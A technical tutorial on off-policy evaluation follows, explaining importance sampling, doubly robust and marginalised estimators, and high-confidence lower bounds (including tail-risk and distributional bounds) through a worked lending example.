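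Thomas shows this in a simulated grid in which an agent makes up to 100 moves. The behaviour policy moved at random, and the policy under evaluation had a true score of 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The estimate from 500,000 trajectories was correct to three decimal places, but few organisations have that many records of long decision sequences.

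### Changing how the weights are used

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions cannot have affected it. In Thomas's grid, this narrowed the range of single-trajectory estimates to between 0.8 and 1.6. The improvement depended on where zero fell on the reward scale. Shifting the rewards so that none is negative makes confidence bounds easier to compute, but when Thomas did this, the largest estimate rose back to 60.

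For many long-run constraints, per-decision importance sampling has no advantage over ordinary importance sampling. If the only outcome is a customer's savings after the last decision, for example, every decision comes before that outcome, so the two methods are identical.

Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. Suppose that 60 of the lender's 100 records happen to be approvals, 36 of them with growing savings, and 40 are refusals, 16 of them with growing savings. Ordinary importance sampling gives (36 × 1.6 + 16 × 0.4)/100 = 0.64. The weights add up to 112, so the weighted version gives 64/112 = 0.57, much closer to the true value of 0.56.

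Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that person's outcome, whose expected value is the behaviour policy's average of 0.50. The bias disappears as the number of records grows. Thomas also proves that an earlier method of combining per-decision and weighted importance sampling can converge to a wrong value as the data grows, and gives a corrected version.

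A weighted estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns, so it looks plausible even when it depends on very little data. After 50 decisions, an estimate of 0.6 might depend almost entirely on two or three customers.

### Adding a model

The lender could also fit a model of how customers respond and use it to calculate the candidate policy's average outcome. For a single decision, the lender would estimate the average outcome after approval and after refusal. For a sequence of decisions, a common method is fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a function to predict the return from each state and action if the candidate policy makes all later decisions. In each round, the function is fitted to the immediate reward plus the value that the previous round's function gave to the next state.

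A fitted model avoids the product of weights, but its errors are hard to detect. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the type of model cannot represent the true environment, the resulting bias generally cannot be measured from the data.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, review a proof that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data and a set of functions that contains the correct one. The usual guarantee needs a stronger condition, called Bellman completeness, which requires that whenever a round of the method starts from a function in the set, the ideal result of that round is also in the set. A larger set can violate this condition more badly than a smaller one, so switching to a more flexible model does not reliably fix the problem. Jiang and Xie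 also report a proof that no algorithm can guarantee an accurate estimate from a feasible amount of data if it can rely only on having a set that contains the correct function and records that cover what the candidate policy does.

Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights. For one decision, the estimate from each record is

V̂ + w(Y − Q̂(a)),

where Q̂(a) is the model's prediction for the recorded action and V̂ is the model's prediction of the average under the candidate. The weighted term corrects the model's errors. Suppose the lender's model has the effect of loans backwards and predicts 0.4 after approval and 0.6 after refusal. On its own, it would put the candidate's average at 0.44. The average correction is

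0.5 × 1.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.12,

which brings the estimate to 0.56. A bad model therefore causes no bias if the action probabilities are right, while a good one reduces the variance. With a perfect model, the variance per record falls from 0.486 to 0.326.

Jiang and Li extend this to sequences by applying the correction at every step, working backwards from the last one:

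estimate from step t = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ(rₜ + γ × estimate from step t+1 − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)),

where wₜ is the ratio for that step alone. To keep the estimate unbiased, the lender must fit the model on different records from the ones it uses for the correction. It can split the records in half, fit a model on each half, use it to correct the other half, and average the two results.

In Jiang and Li's tests on Mountain Car, a simulated task with 100 steps, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than ordinary or weighted importance sampling for all four candidate policies. It was usually more accurate than both even when a constant guess replaced its model. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling was as accurate as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four candidates.

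An estimator can also use importance weights for part of a trajectory and a fitted model for the rest. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, describes one such estimator, MAGIC, and notes that it can be particularly useful when the model captures only some parts of the world well.

### When growth with the horizon is unavoidable

Even with a perfect model, some variance remains because the squared weight still multiplies the randomness in people's outcomes. In the lending example, the remaining variance is 1.36 × 0.24 = 0.326, where 1.36 is the average squared weight and 0.24 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 0.6 or 0.4. The average squared weight keeps growing with more decisions.

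Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can do better without further assumptions. Their theorem covers discrete observations and actions with a single reward at the end, which is the form of many delayed outcomes. It makes no assumption that the latest observation tells us everything relevant about the past. Under these conditions, the variance per record is at least

Σₜ E[(w₁ × … × wₜ₋₁)² Var(V(sₜ) | everything before sₜ)],

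where V(sₜ) is the expected outcome from step t onwards under the candidate, and the sum includes a final term for the randomness of the outcome itself. A doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions attains this bound.

Suppose the lender makes H decisions about each customer and then records whether savings have grown, which has a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the customer's history. The final term of the variance bound alone is then 0.24 × 1.36ᴴ. With 10,000 records, the standard error of any unbiased estimator is at least 0.023 after 10 decisions, 0.11 after 20 and 10.7 after 50. An estimate with a standard error of 10.7 is useless when the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Biased estimators can have less variance (one that always returned 0.5 would have none), but their accuracy then depends on something other than the data.

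It helps most to assume that the records contain a Markov state, as in a Markov decision process, so that a customer's earlier history doesn't matter once the state is known. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a process that has one state and two actions. Records of randomly chosen actions quickly show what each action does, so evaluating any policy should be easy. But importance sampling treats each sequence of actions as a separate case, so to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action, it still needs exponentially many records in the number of steps.

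Marginalised importance sampling makes use of the state. Instead of asking how much more likely the candidate would be to produce a customer's whole history, it asks how much more often the candidate would bring customers to their present state. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate this one step at a time:

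1. Count how many recorded customers are in each state at the first step.
2. Reweight the actions at that step alone to estimate how customers would move to their next states under the candidate.
3. Repeat for each later step, which gives the share of customers who would be in each state under the candidate.
4. Divide this share by the recorded share, and use the ratio to weight the rewards that follow.

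The mean squared error of this estimator grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of steps, and is within a factor of H of the best possible. This result requires that the records include the state, that there are few enough states to count, and that the behaviour policy reaches every state the candidate would reach. If each loan decision affected only that year's savings, the lender would not need to multiply weights across years, and its 10,000 records would have an effective sample size of 7,353 for every year's outcome.

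If something does carry over and the records leave it out, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose that the lender makes two decisions about each customer, one a year, and savings grow unless the customer gets two loans in a row. The candidate policy gives two loans to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of customers, so its true average is 0.36. If the state leaves out the first decision, the lender sees only that savings grew for half the customers with a loan in the second year and for all of those without one. Marginalised weights then give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60, so the policy appears to pass the threshold of 0.50 when it actually fails. Weights for the whole trajectory correctly give 0.36, as would marginalised weights if the state included the previous decision.

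Putting the customer's entire history into the state would make the state Markov, but Jiang and Xie point out that the ratio of state frequencies then becomes the original product of weights. The method therefore helps only if a short summary of the history is enough to make the state Markov.

| Method | Uses recorded action probabilities | Needs a Markov state | Unbiased | Error with one late outcome and many decisions |
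|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Yes | No | Yes | Grows exponentially |
| Per-decision | Yes | No | Yes | The same as importance sampling |
| Weighted | Yes | No | Only in the limit | Few records determine the estimate |
| Doubly robust | Yes | No | Yes, if the model comes from separate data | Smaller, but still grows exponentially |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | No | Yes | No | Can avoid exponential growth, but depends on the choice of model |
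| Marginalised | Yes | Yes | Only in the limit | Grows polynomially |

Recent work has not removed this trade-off. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) reports that efficient methods exist when the system is Markov and the records include every state through which long-term effects pass. Otherwise, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, still tends to grow exponentially. The paper belongs to a recent line of research that considers only policies close to the current one. If the lender did the same and considered a candidate that approves with probability 0.55 rather than 0.8, the mean squared weight per decision would be only 1.01, and 10,000 records would have an effective sample size of about 6,080 after 50 decisions.

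Having only a small difference between the recorded policy and the new one is less helpful when the policies hardly randomise. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) considers a policy that always takes one action in each situation and another that takes the same action with probability 1 − ε. If the records come from the first policy, every trajectory has a weight of (1 − ε)ᴴ for evaluating the second, where H is the number of decisions. With ε = 0.05 and H = 100, the weight is about 0.006. The records contain no examples of what happens when the second policy acts differently from the first.

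### Recorded probabilities and hidden causes

So far, we have assumed that the lender knows the probability of each recorded action. Many organisations record the action but not its probability, which they estimate afterwards from the other information in the file. This can introduce a bias that more data cannot remove.

Suppose that loans do harm and that half the applicants have relatives who could help them in an emergency, but that the records don't include this information.

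| Applicant | Savings grow after approval | Savings grow after refusal | Old approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has help from relatives | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Has no such help | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The approval probabilities differ because loan officers ask about relatives in interviews. The candidate policy would approve each applicant with probability 0.8, so its true average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

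The officers approved half of all applicants, so an analyst who has only the files estimates an approval probability of 0.5 for everyone. Savings grew for 52% of approved applicants and 48% of refused ones, because the officers mostly approved people who were better off anyway. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.512, so a harmful policy passes the threshold of 0.50.

If the officers had written down the probability they used for each applicant, the weights would be 1 for everyone with help from relatives, 4 for approved applicants without it and 0.25 for refused ones without it. The estimate would then be

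0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.44.

The analyst needs to know only the probabilities, not anything about the relatives. If software makes the decisions at random with known probabilities, nothing outside the file can influence both the decision and the outcome. This no longer holds if staff sometimes override the software and the log still has the software's probability.

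Doubly robust estimators offer partial protection when the probabilities are unknown. Jiang and Li explain that the estimate still converges to the correct value as the amount of data grows if either the estimated probabilities or the outcome model is correct. In this example, both are wrong for the same reason. A model fitted to the files predicts 0.52 after approval and 0.48 after refusal, so the doubly robust estimate is also 0.512.

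Some methods try to correct for hidden causes using other variables that are related to them. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) does this with two "bridge functions", which link the observed variables to the effects of the hidden causes. The bias of its doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the errors in the two functions, so it is small if both are fairly accurate. But suitable variables must exist, and the lender would have to use what it knows about its applicants to argue that they do.

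When decisions are made in sequence, an unrecorded cause can bias estimates even if the probabilities of the logged actions are known. For example, a customer's relatives may affect the outcome every year without being recorded, in which case the recorded state is not Markov. Importance weights for whole trajectories remain valid, but fitted Q-evaluation and marginalised weights may not, because they rely on the Markov property.

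### What a reviewer should ask for

Anyone approving a policy based on such an estimate should first ask whether the action probabilities come from a log or a model. Three other figures help show whether the records can support the estimate.

**The largest weight's share of the total** shows how much the estimate depends on one customer. If one customer has 30% of the total weight, changing that customer's outcome from 0 to 1 would raise a weighted estimate by 0.30. The average weight should be close to 1. A much lower average means that support is missing or that the sample lacks the rare records with large weights.

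The effective sample size is usually calculated from the weights w as (Σw)²/Σw². For 50 approvals and 50 refusals in the lending example, it is 100²/136 = 73.5. When decisions are repeated, the reviewer should ask for the figure at each step, to see where the effective sample becomes too small.

A low effective sample size is a reliable sign of a problem, but a moderate one does not rule one out. The formula never gives less than 1, so it could not produce the true figure of 0.002 after 50 decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the exact variance of the weights rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the trajectories that contribute most of the variance were too rare to appear. The reviewer should also ask for the theoretical effective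 sample size, which the lender can calculate in simple cases like this one, or at least for the largest weight that the two policies allow.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the weights often grew so large that calculations with them exceeded the largest number the software could store. Replacing the resulting infinite variances with finite values produced misleading results. The paper advises being highly sceptical of any conclusion when calculations overflow in this way.

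The **unsupported share** is the probability, averaged over all recorded situations, that the candidate policy takes an action the behaviour policy never took in that situation. Suppose a lender's behaviour policy always refused a certain 5% of applicants, and the candidate would approve them with probability 0.8. The unsupported share is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the true average could then be up to 0.04 higher than the estimate's expected value. A lender with a limit on harm should add 0.04 to its estimate before comparing it with the limit.

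If 4% of the candidate's actions lack support at each of 20 steps, independently across steps, 56% of its trajectories would include at least one such action. With marginalised weights, the check applies to combinations of state and action. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which uses such weights to evaluate AI agents, requires the data to include every combination that the new policy can reach, and warns that the estimate may be imprecise if the policy often reaches combinations that are rare in the data. The lender cannot fully check for these problems in advance, because its records may not show which states its customers would reach under the candidate.

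## Turning the estimate into a bound on the average outcome

The lender's estimate of 0.56 is above the threshold of 0.50. But with 100 records its standard error is 0.07, so a policy with a true average below 0.50 could easily produce the same estimate. The lender needs to calculate from the records a number L that rarely exceeds the candidate's true average. The lender can then adopt the candidate only if L is at least 0.50.

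### What a one-sided bound promises

A lower bound with failure probability δ satisfies

Pr(L ≤ V(π_c)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V(π_c) is the candidate's true average. The probability refers to the records. If the lender could collect its records afresh many times and calculate L each time, then with δ = 0.05, L would be too high in at most 5% of the repetitions. A policy whose true average is below 0.50 therefore passes with a probability of at most 5%.

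The test passes an unacceptable policy at most 5% of the time, but a policy that has passed may still have less than a 95% probability of being acceptable. If a lender tested 100 policies that all had a true average of 0.49, up to five would pass on average, and all of those would be unacceptable. A policy can also fail without being harmful, since the lender may just have too few records.

The bound is one-sided because the lender only needs protection against overestimating a benefit. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its lower end is below the one-sided 95% bound. For a harm, such as the default rate, the lender needs an upper bound.

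The lender must also choose the candidate policy without looking at the records used to compute the bound. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that nearly all methods for computing off-policy confidence intervals assume the policy is known in advance. The safety test therefore uses separate data.

### Four bounds on the same records

Let X = wY be an applicant's weighted outcome and let X̄ be its average over n records. In the lending example, X is 1.6 with probability 0.3 (approved, savings grew), 0.4 with probability 0.2 (refused, savings grew) and 0 otherwise. X has mean 0.56 and standard deviation 0.697.

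Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent records and a known range. If X lies between 0 and b, it gives

L = X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound because it holds for any distribution within the range. With b = 1.6, δ = 0.05 and X̄ = 0.56, L reaches 0.50 at 1,066 records. The number of records needed grows with the square of b, which makes the bound impractical for long sequences of decisions. After ten decisions, the largest weight is 110 and the same margin of 0.06 requires about 5 million records, rising to about 61 billion after 20 decisions.

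Hoeffding's bound ignores how much the outcomes vary. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) points out that it stays wide even when they hardly vary at all. The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, uses the sample variance S²:

L = X̄ − √(2S² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The range b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. This helps when outcomes vary little compared with their range, but the lender's outcomes vary a lot. Their standard deviation is 0.697, and the maximum possible for values between 0 and 1.6 is 0.8. The lender would need about 1,420 records, more than with Hoeffding's inequality.

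Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of values below every level is within ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true share. The bound is the average of the worst distribution that fits, found by moving a share ε of the probability from the largest observed values to zero. It therefore depends on the largest value in the sample, not the largest possible one. In the example both are 1.6, so the average falls by 1.6ε and the lender needs 1,312 records. The records must also be identically distributed, which rules out combining data from different behaviour policies.

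The Student t bound is

L = X̄ − t × S/√n,

where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 here. It is exact if X has a normal distribution. The lender's X takes only three values, so the bound relies on the average of many records being close to normal.

| Bound | Main assumption beyond independent records | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Average close to normal, standard deviation known | 366 |
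| Student t | Average close to normal | 368 |
| Hoeffding | Known range | 1,066 |
| Anderson | Identical distribution, known minimum | 1,312 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | 1,420 |

### How many records to plan for

These counts assume that the estimate lands exactly on 0.56. In practice it falls below 0.56 about half the time, so a lender with 366 records has only an even chance of passing a good policy. For an 80% chance, the margin of 0.06 must cover 1.645 standard errors for the bound plus another 0.842 for bad luck:

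n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.697 / 0.06)² ≈ 836.

With Hoeffding's bound, the same chance takes about 1,800 records.

A more cautious candidate can need more data to pass. If the candidate approved with probability 0.65, its average outcome would be 0.53, and by the normal approximation it would need about 975 records instead of 366. A candidate that approved everyone would need only 228. A bigger change in policy makes the estimate noisier, but here the gain over the threshold grows faster than the noise.

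Each extra constraint also raises the number of records needed. A lender that wants at most a 5% chance of error across two groups can allow 2.5% for each, since the chance that either bound fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing. Under the normal approximation, the lender then needs about 520 records per group. *SNPL* (2025) combines this rule, called a union bound, with the empirical Bernstein inequality to cover several outcomes and policies at once. Its bounds hold at every sample size but may be conservative.

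### Cutting off the largest weighted returns

For long sequences of decisions, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to remove b from the bound. They replace each weighted return X by Y = min(X, c), where c is a fixed cut-off, and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to Y:

L = Ȳ − √(2S² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where S² is now the sample variance of Y.

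Cutting a value down to c never raises it, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is the candidate's true average. Y lies between 0 and c, so the inequality gives a valid lower bound on the mean of Y, which is also a lower bound on the candidate's true average. The method introduces bias, but only downward, which keeps the bound cautious. It also allows different cut-offs for records from different behaviour policies.

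A high cut-off makes the last term large, while a low one discards too much of the return. The best cut-off c depends on the data, but the proof requires c to be independent of the records used to calculate the bound. If the lender tried many cut-offs and kept the highest L, it would tend to keep a bound that was too high by chance. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a selection method they call ad hoc, in which they predict from a twentieth of the trajectories which c will give the highest bound, then calculate the bound from the rest.

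One test of the method used mountain car, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with 20 decisions per trajectory and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In 100,000 trajectories, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. The best cut-off was about 100.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.154 |
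| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The two negative bounds are correct but useless, because everyone already knows that the return is at least 0.

The argument needs returns that cannot be negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that if rewards can be negative, the analyst must first shift and rescale them using a known lower limit. Cutting off a harm would understate it, so an upper bound on harm needs another approach. If Y stands for the harm, the lender can weight 1 − Y, the absence of harm, find a lower bound on its average, and subtract that bound from 1. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this the mirroring trick and trace its use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues.

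The second test used a digital marketing simulator that Adobe built from data on visitors to a Fortune 50 company's website. For each visitor, a policy made 20 choices between two classes of advertisement, based on 31 features, and each click earned a reward of 1. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, the 95% lower bound for the candidate was 0.077, just above the existing policy's average. With 5 million, the bound was 0.0803, and it reached 0.081 after the candidate was deployed in the simulator for another million trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality, by comparison, never gave a bound above −22.

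The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect 2 million trajectories within a couple of weeks. Few lenders have nearly that many customers, and they would also have to wait years for the outcomes.

### When bootstrap and t bounds fail

Approximate bounds need much less data. To calculate a bootstrap bound, the lender draws n records at random from its n records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 5th percentile of the results as L. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that for importance-sampled returns, this can reduce the data needed by an order of magnitude compared with concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. The paper calls such bounds "semi-safe" because they approximate the permitted error rate instead of guaranteeing it. They assume that the sample represents the population,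 which can be badly wrong when a few rare records carry huge weights.

Suppose that a lender used to give large loans to one applicant in 1,000 and small loans to the rest, and that the candidate policy would give large loans to 20%. Savings grow for 90% of people with small loans and for nobody with a large one. The candidate's true average is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A large loan has a weight of 200 and a small one a weight of 0.8. In 37% of samples of 1,000 records, there are no large loans at all. In those samples, the bootstrap and t methods typically give these 95% bounds:

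| Quantity and estimator | Bound | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Savings grow: lower bound, ordinary importance sampling | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Savings grow: lower bound, weighted importance sampling | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Savings do not grow: upper bound, ordinary importance sampling | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The second and third bounds fail at least 37% of the time instead of 5%. Resampling can't correct this, because it never draws a large loan that isn't in the records, and the sample standard deviation is small for the same reason. The first bound still holds because missing records can only lower an ordinary estimate of a benefit. In general, a heavy upper tail makes a lower bound from ordinary importance sampling too cautious and an upper bound too optimistic. A variant of the bootstrap called BCa adjusts for the skew of the estimates, but it resamples the same incomplete records. The mirroring trick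 would work here, since subtracting 0.71 from 1 gives an upper bound of 0.29.

Bootstrapping a fitted model does not remove the model's bias. With more data, the bootstrap distribution can narrow around the wrong value, so the bound looks more reliable even though it is less likely to hold.

### Checking the bound more than once

Savings figures arrive month by month as loans reach their second anniversary. If L is 0.48 after 400 records, the lender will want to wait for more and recalculate. But the bounds above limit the chance of error to δ only at a single sample size chosen in advance. A lender that keeps recalculating until the policy passes gives a bad policy many chances to pass. The marketing test also has this problem. With three bounds at 5% each, the chance that at least one is too high could be as much as 15%.

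The lender could plan five checks and allow a 1% chance of error for each. Under the normal approximation, a check would then need 732 typical records to clear the threshold instead of 366. With a confidence sequence, the lender doesn't have to plan the checks. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that are all correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the lender can check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

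Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct such bounds from an imaginary gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the candidate's average is v. In the simplest version, each record multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(wY − v).

The gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the record and keeps it small enough that wealth cannot become negative. If the claim is true, wY averages v and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the lender can reject any v against which the gambler's wealth has reached 20. The lower bound is the smallest v the lender has not rejected.

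In the lender's case, suppose the gambler bets against v = 0.50 with λ = 0.13. An approved applicant whose savings grow multiplies wealth by 1.143, a refused applicant whose savings grow multiplies it by 0.987, and anyone else multiplies it by 0.935. With typical records, wealth reaches 20 after about 773 applicants. The same bet earns more against lower values of v, so L is then above 0.50. This method needs fewer records than Hoeffding's bound and remains valid however often the lender checks. However, 0.13 is close to the best stake for these probabilities. A lender that did not know them would need more records, because it would have to learn a good stake as the records arrived.

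Karampatziakis and colleagues also used the method for "gated deployment", in which a new policy is held back while the old one continues to collect data. On images of handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct label, the method needed 657 records to conclude with 99% confidence that the new policy was better. An ordinary trial of both policies needed 440, but the untested policy made half of the decisions in that trial.

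Their main method needs a known limit on the weights, while the bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues do not. For example, a medical trial might give most patients a new treatment with probability 1/5, but give it to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. For a policy that treats everyone, nearly all the non-zero weights are 5, but Hoeffding's bound would use the maximum of 1,000. The betting bound depends on how much the actual records vary. The behaviour policy can also change as the data come in, provided the log contains the probabilities used at each decision.

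Waudby-Smith and colleagues also adapted their method to a fixed sample size. In simulations it gave tighter intervals than the cut-off method, though they caution that the comparison was not comprehensive. The betting bound assumes that the candidate's average stays constant, and it failed in one of their simulations when the average changed abruptly. They offer a different bound for the average to date.

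### Recent bounds for single decisions

In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) remove the need to choose a stake. Their gambler divides the initial wealth among all possible constant stakes and lets each part grow. After n records, total wealth is at least the wealth from the best constant stake divided by √(π(n + 1)), where π is the number 3.14. They prove that the resulting lower bound approaches the true average at a rate that depends on the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes, even if the weights have no upper limit.

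In a mild case like the lender's, this flexibility requires a lot of data. The simpler version that Ryu and colleagues used in their experiments would need about 1,900 typical records. They used it to choose among 48 policies on three datasets at three sample sizes, and in all nine cases it was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best, though its advantage over the empirical Bernstein inequality was often small.

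The lender can do much better when the data have a known range and it will check only once. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) describes an interval by Gaffke as the previous best in practice among those valid for finite samples. To calculate Gaffke's lower bound, the lender adds an extra 0 to its weighted outcomes, draws random shares that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values. It repeats the drawing and averaging many times and takes the 5th percentile of the averages. The lender would need roughly 375 typical records, almost as few as with the normal approximation.

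*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that Gaffke's bounds are at least as tight as those from optimised betting. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* proposes a betting strategy that calculates the best bets for an idealised normal experiment and uses similar bets on the real data. The resulting interval is meant to be valid at every sample size and to approach the width of the normal approximation as the sample grows. Given these results, a lender with one decision per applicant, a known range and one planned check has little reason to accept the risks of a t or bootstrap bound.

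### Bounds for weighted estimates and long sequences

A bound based on weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised, has to allow for bias as well as random variation. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a bound of the form

L = B × (estimate − ε) − √(x/(2n)),

with a failure probability of 2e⁻ˣ. Here ε allows for random variation and B, a number between 0 and 1, corrects for bias. The analyst estimates both by simulating new actions from the behaviour policy for the recorded situations, which requires knowing its probabilities for every action and not just those it took. The last term allows for chance in who applied. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, it alone is 0.043, most of the lender's margin of 0.06.

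The lender could not use this bound anyway. The proof assumes that in each situation exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, as when a classifier picks a label, but savings can grow after either approval or refusal. In a test on a problem the theorem covers, with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, the bound was below the true value in all 100 runs and was tighter than its main competitors at low failure probabilities. An approximate method called empirical likelihood came much closer to the true value on average, but exceeded it too often when δ was small.

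None of these bounds avoids the exponential growth of weights over long sequences. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, instead use the Markov state. They consider a set of functions that might give the candidate's expected return from each state and action. For the true function, the current value should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, apart from random error. The method keeps every function whose errors on the records are small enough to be due to chance, then finds the lowest and highest returns these functions predict.

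This method doesn't require known action probabilities, and it allows records to depend on each other, such as repeated decisions about the same customer. In tests on two control tasks and a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, the intervals contained the true return at least as often as their stated confidence level required. Intervals from importance sampling were much wider, and bootstrap intervals often missed the true value.

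The guarantee holds only if the true function is in the set. The data can sometimes rule this out, when no function in the set fits the records, but can never confirm it. A larger set is more likely to contain the true function but gives a wider interval. A lender making decisions over many years would therefore have to justify its choice of set to a reviewer as well as report the bound.

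## Bounding tail risks and other outcomes that are not averages

A policy can seriously harm a few people without changing the average outcome. Suppose the lender records savings after two years on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone it refuses ends at 50. Of the applicants it approves, 95% end at 52 and 5% end at 12. Since 0.95 × 52 + 0.05 × 12 = 50, every policy has an average of 50, so either all policies satisfy a constraint on the average or none do.

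| Approval probability | Average | Variance | 5th percentile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 38 | 50 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 60.8 | 50 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 76 | 12 | 12 |

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) for a tail of 5%. In general,

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 0 to α,

where the quantile Q(u) is the lowest value that at least a share u of people end at or below. A constraint on it has the form g(π) = τ − CVaR_α(π). With α = 0.05 and τ = 30, the behaviour policy passes and the candidate, which approves with probability 0.8, fails.

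The 5th percentile does not depend on how far outcomes fall below it. Under the candidate, 4% of applicants end at 12, but the 5th percentile is still 50, and it would be 50 even if those applicants ended at 0. Variance counts unusually large gains as well as losses, so a policy that left 95% of people at 48 and 5% at 88 would have the same average and variance as approving everyone.

Even the full distribution doesn't show which people have which outcomes. If a policy moved 5% of people from 52 to 12 and another 5% from 12 to 52, every figure in the table would stay the same.

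### Estimating the whole distribution

Multiplying each outcome by its importance weight gives the right average but the wrong spread. In the earlier example, where the outcome was 1 if savings grew, the weighted outcomes have a variance of 0.486, while outcomes under the candidate have a variance of 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid this problem by weighting people instead of outcomes. They estimate the cumulative distribution function F(v), which is the probability that the return is at most v:

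F̂(v) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 1{Gᵢ ≤ v}.

Here Gᵢ is the return in record i, wᵢ is the record's weight, and the indicator 1{Gᵢ ≤ v} is 1 if the return is at most v and 0 otherwise. For any fixed v, the estimate is an ordinary importance-sampled average of a yes-or-no outcome, so it is unbiased for the same reason as before.

In 400 typical records, the lender has 10 approved applicants at 12, 190 approved applicants at 52 and 200 refused applicants at 50. The weights are 1.6 for approvals and 0.4 for refusals, so

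- F̂(12) = 10 × 1.6 / 400 = 0.04,
- F̂(50) = 0.04 + 200 × 0.4 / 400 = 0.24,
- F̂(52) = 0.24 + 190 × 1.6 / 400 = 1.

The estimated distribution therefore puts 4% of people at 12, 20% at 50 and 76% at 52, and the lender can calculate any quantity in the table from it. In a real sample, the estimated probabilities can add up to more or less than 1. For example, with 220 approvals and 180 refusals, they would add up to 1.06.

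### From a few points to a band

To get bounds, Chandak and colleagues first choose several key points on the outcome scale. At each one they compute a confidence interval for F, using bounds on the mean like those in the previous section. The failure probabilities of these intervals must add up to at most δ.

They then fill the gaps using the fact that F never decreases. If at least 10% of people end at 30 or below, at least 10% end at 40 or below, so a lower limit on F at one value also holds at every higher value, and an upper limit also holds at every lower value. This gives a band that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ. A bound on any quantity is its worst value among the distributions that fit inside the band.

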